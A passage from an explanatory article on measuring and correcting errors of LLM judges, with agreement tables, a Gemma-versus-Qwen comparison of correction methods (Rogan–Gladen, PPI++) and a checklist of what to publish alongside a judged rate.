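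| Subject | Judge verdicts | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Human labels | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3,985 | 79% | 67% | 140 | 156 |
| IT | 3,799 | 80% | 73% | 141 | 142 |
| Human resources | 2,408 | 88% | 82% | 139 | 162 |

The judge's more than 10,000 verdicts added about as much information as 40 extra human labels would have. The judge agreed with people on most sentences, but not much more often than would be expected by chance. It did worse at judging whether answers were relevant to the question. Its rate of relevant answers for IT was about twice the human rate, and its verdicts added the equivalent of three labels to the 88 human labels.

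Martinon and colleagues then simulated better judges and found that a judge would have to agree with people 93% of the time to cut the margin for finance from 7 points to 4. With such a judge, 140 labels would be as informative as 375. They warn that improving the prompt to that level may take longer than another round of labelling. The figures are approximate, because the formula assumes a simple random sample, while the researchers drew three sentences from each group of similar ones. A newer judge might do better than GPT-4o, whose prompt let it use outside knowledge when a sentence was unclear.

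### Comparing two models

A comparison between models is easier to get wrong than a single rate, because the judge may make different errors on each model's text. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade exam answers written by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, s + c − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

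| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the judge's uncorrected rates put the weaker model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made its false lead much larger. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the gap between them, and its interval did not contain the true value. Labelling each model's output separately takes twice as many labels, but without them there is no way to check whether one error table fits both models.

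Comparing raw verdicts can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because an accurate judge's scores contain little noise, so even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

### What to publish with a rate

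Arawjo notes that proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and from NIST, the US standards agency, ask for confidence intervals and for steps to limit judges' errors, but often don't specify a method. For an entailment judge, a report should include:

- **The full prompt, the exact model version and its settings.** An error table applies only to that combination. After a change, researchers can run the new judge on the same labelled claims without asking people to label more.
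- **The judge's shares of true, false and inconclusive**, with the number of claims and of failed calls.
- **The error table as counts.** Percentages would hide that a row rests on ten claims. With the counts, readers can also redo the correction.
- **The source of the labelled claims**, including whether people drew them at random from the same data and whether several models share them.
- **The corrected shares with an interval**, the method, and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers.

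Fiedler also asks researchers to report s + c − 1 for each model, with its own interval. If this value is low, or differs clearly between models, they should make a weaker claim rather than choose the method that gives the most favourable result.
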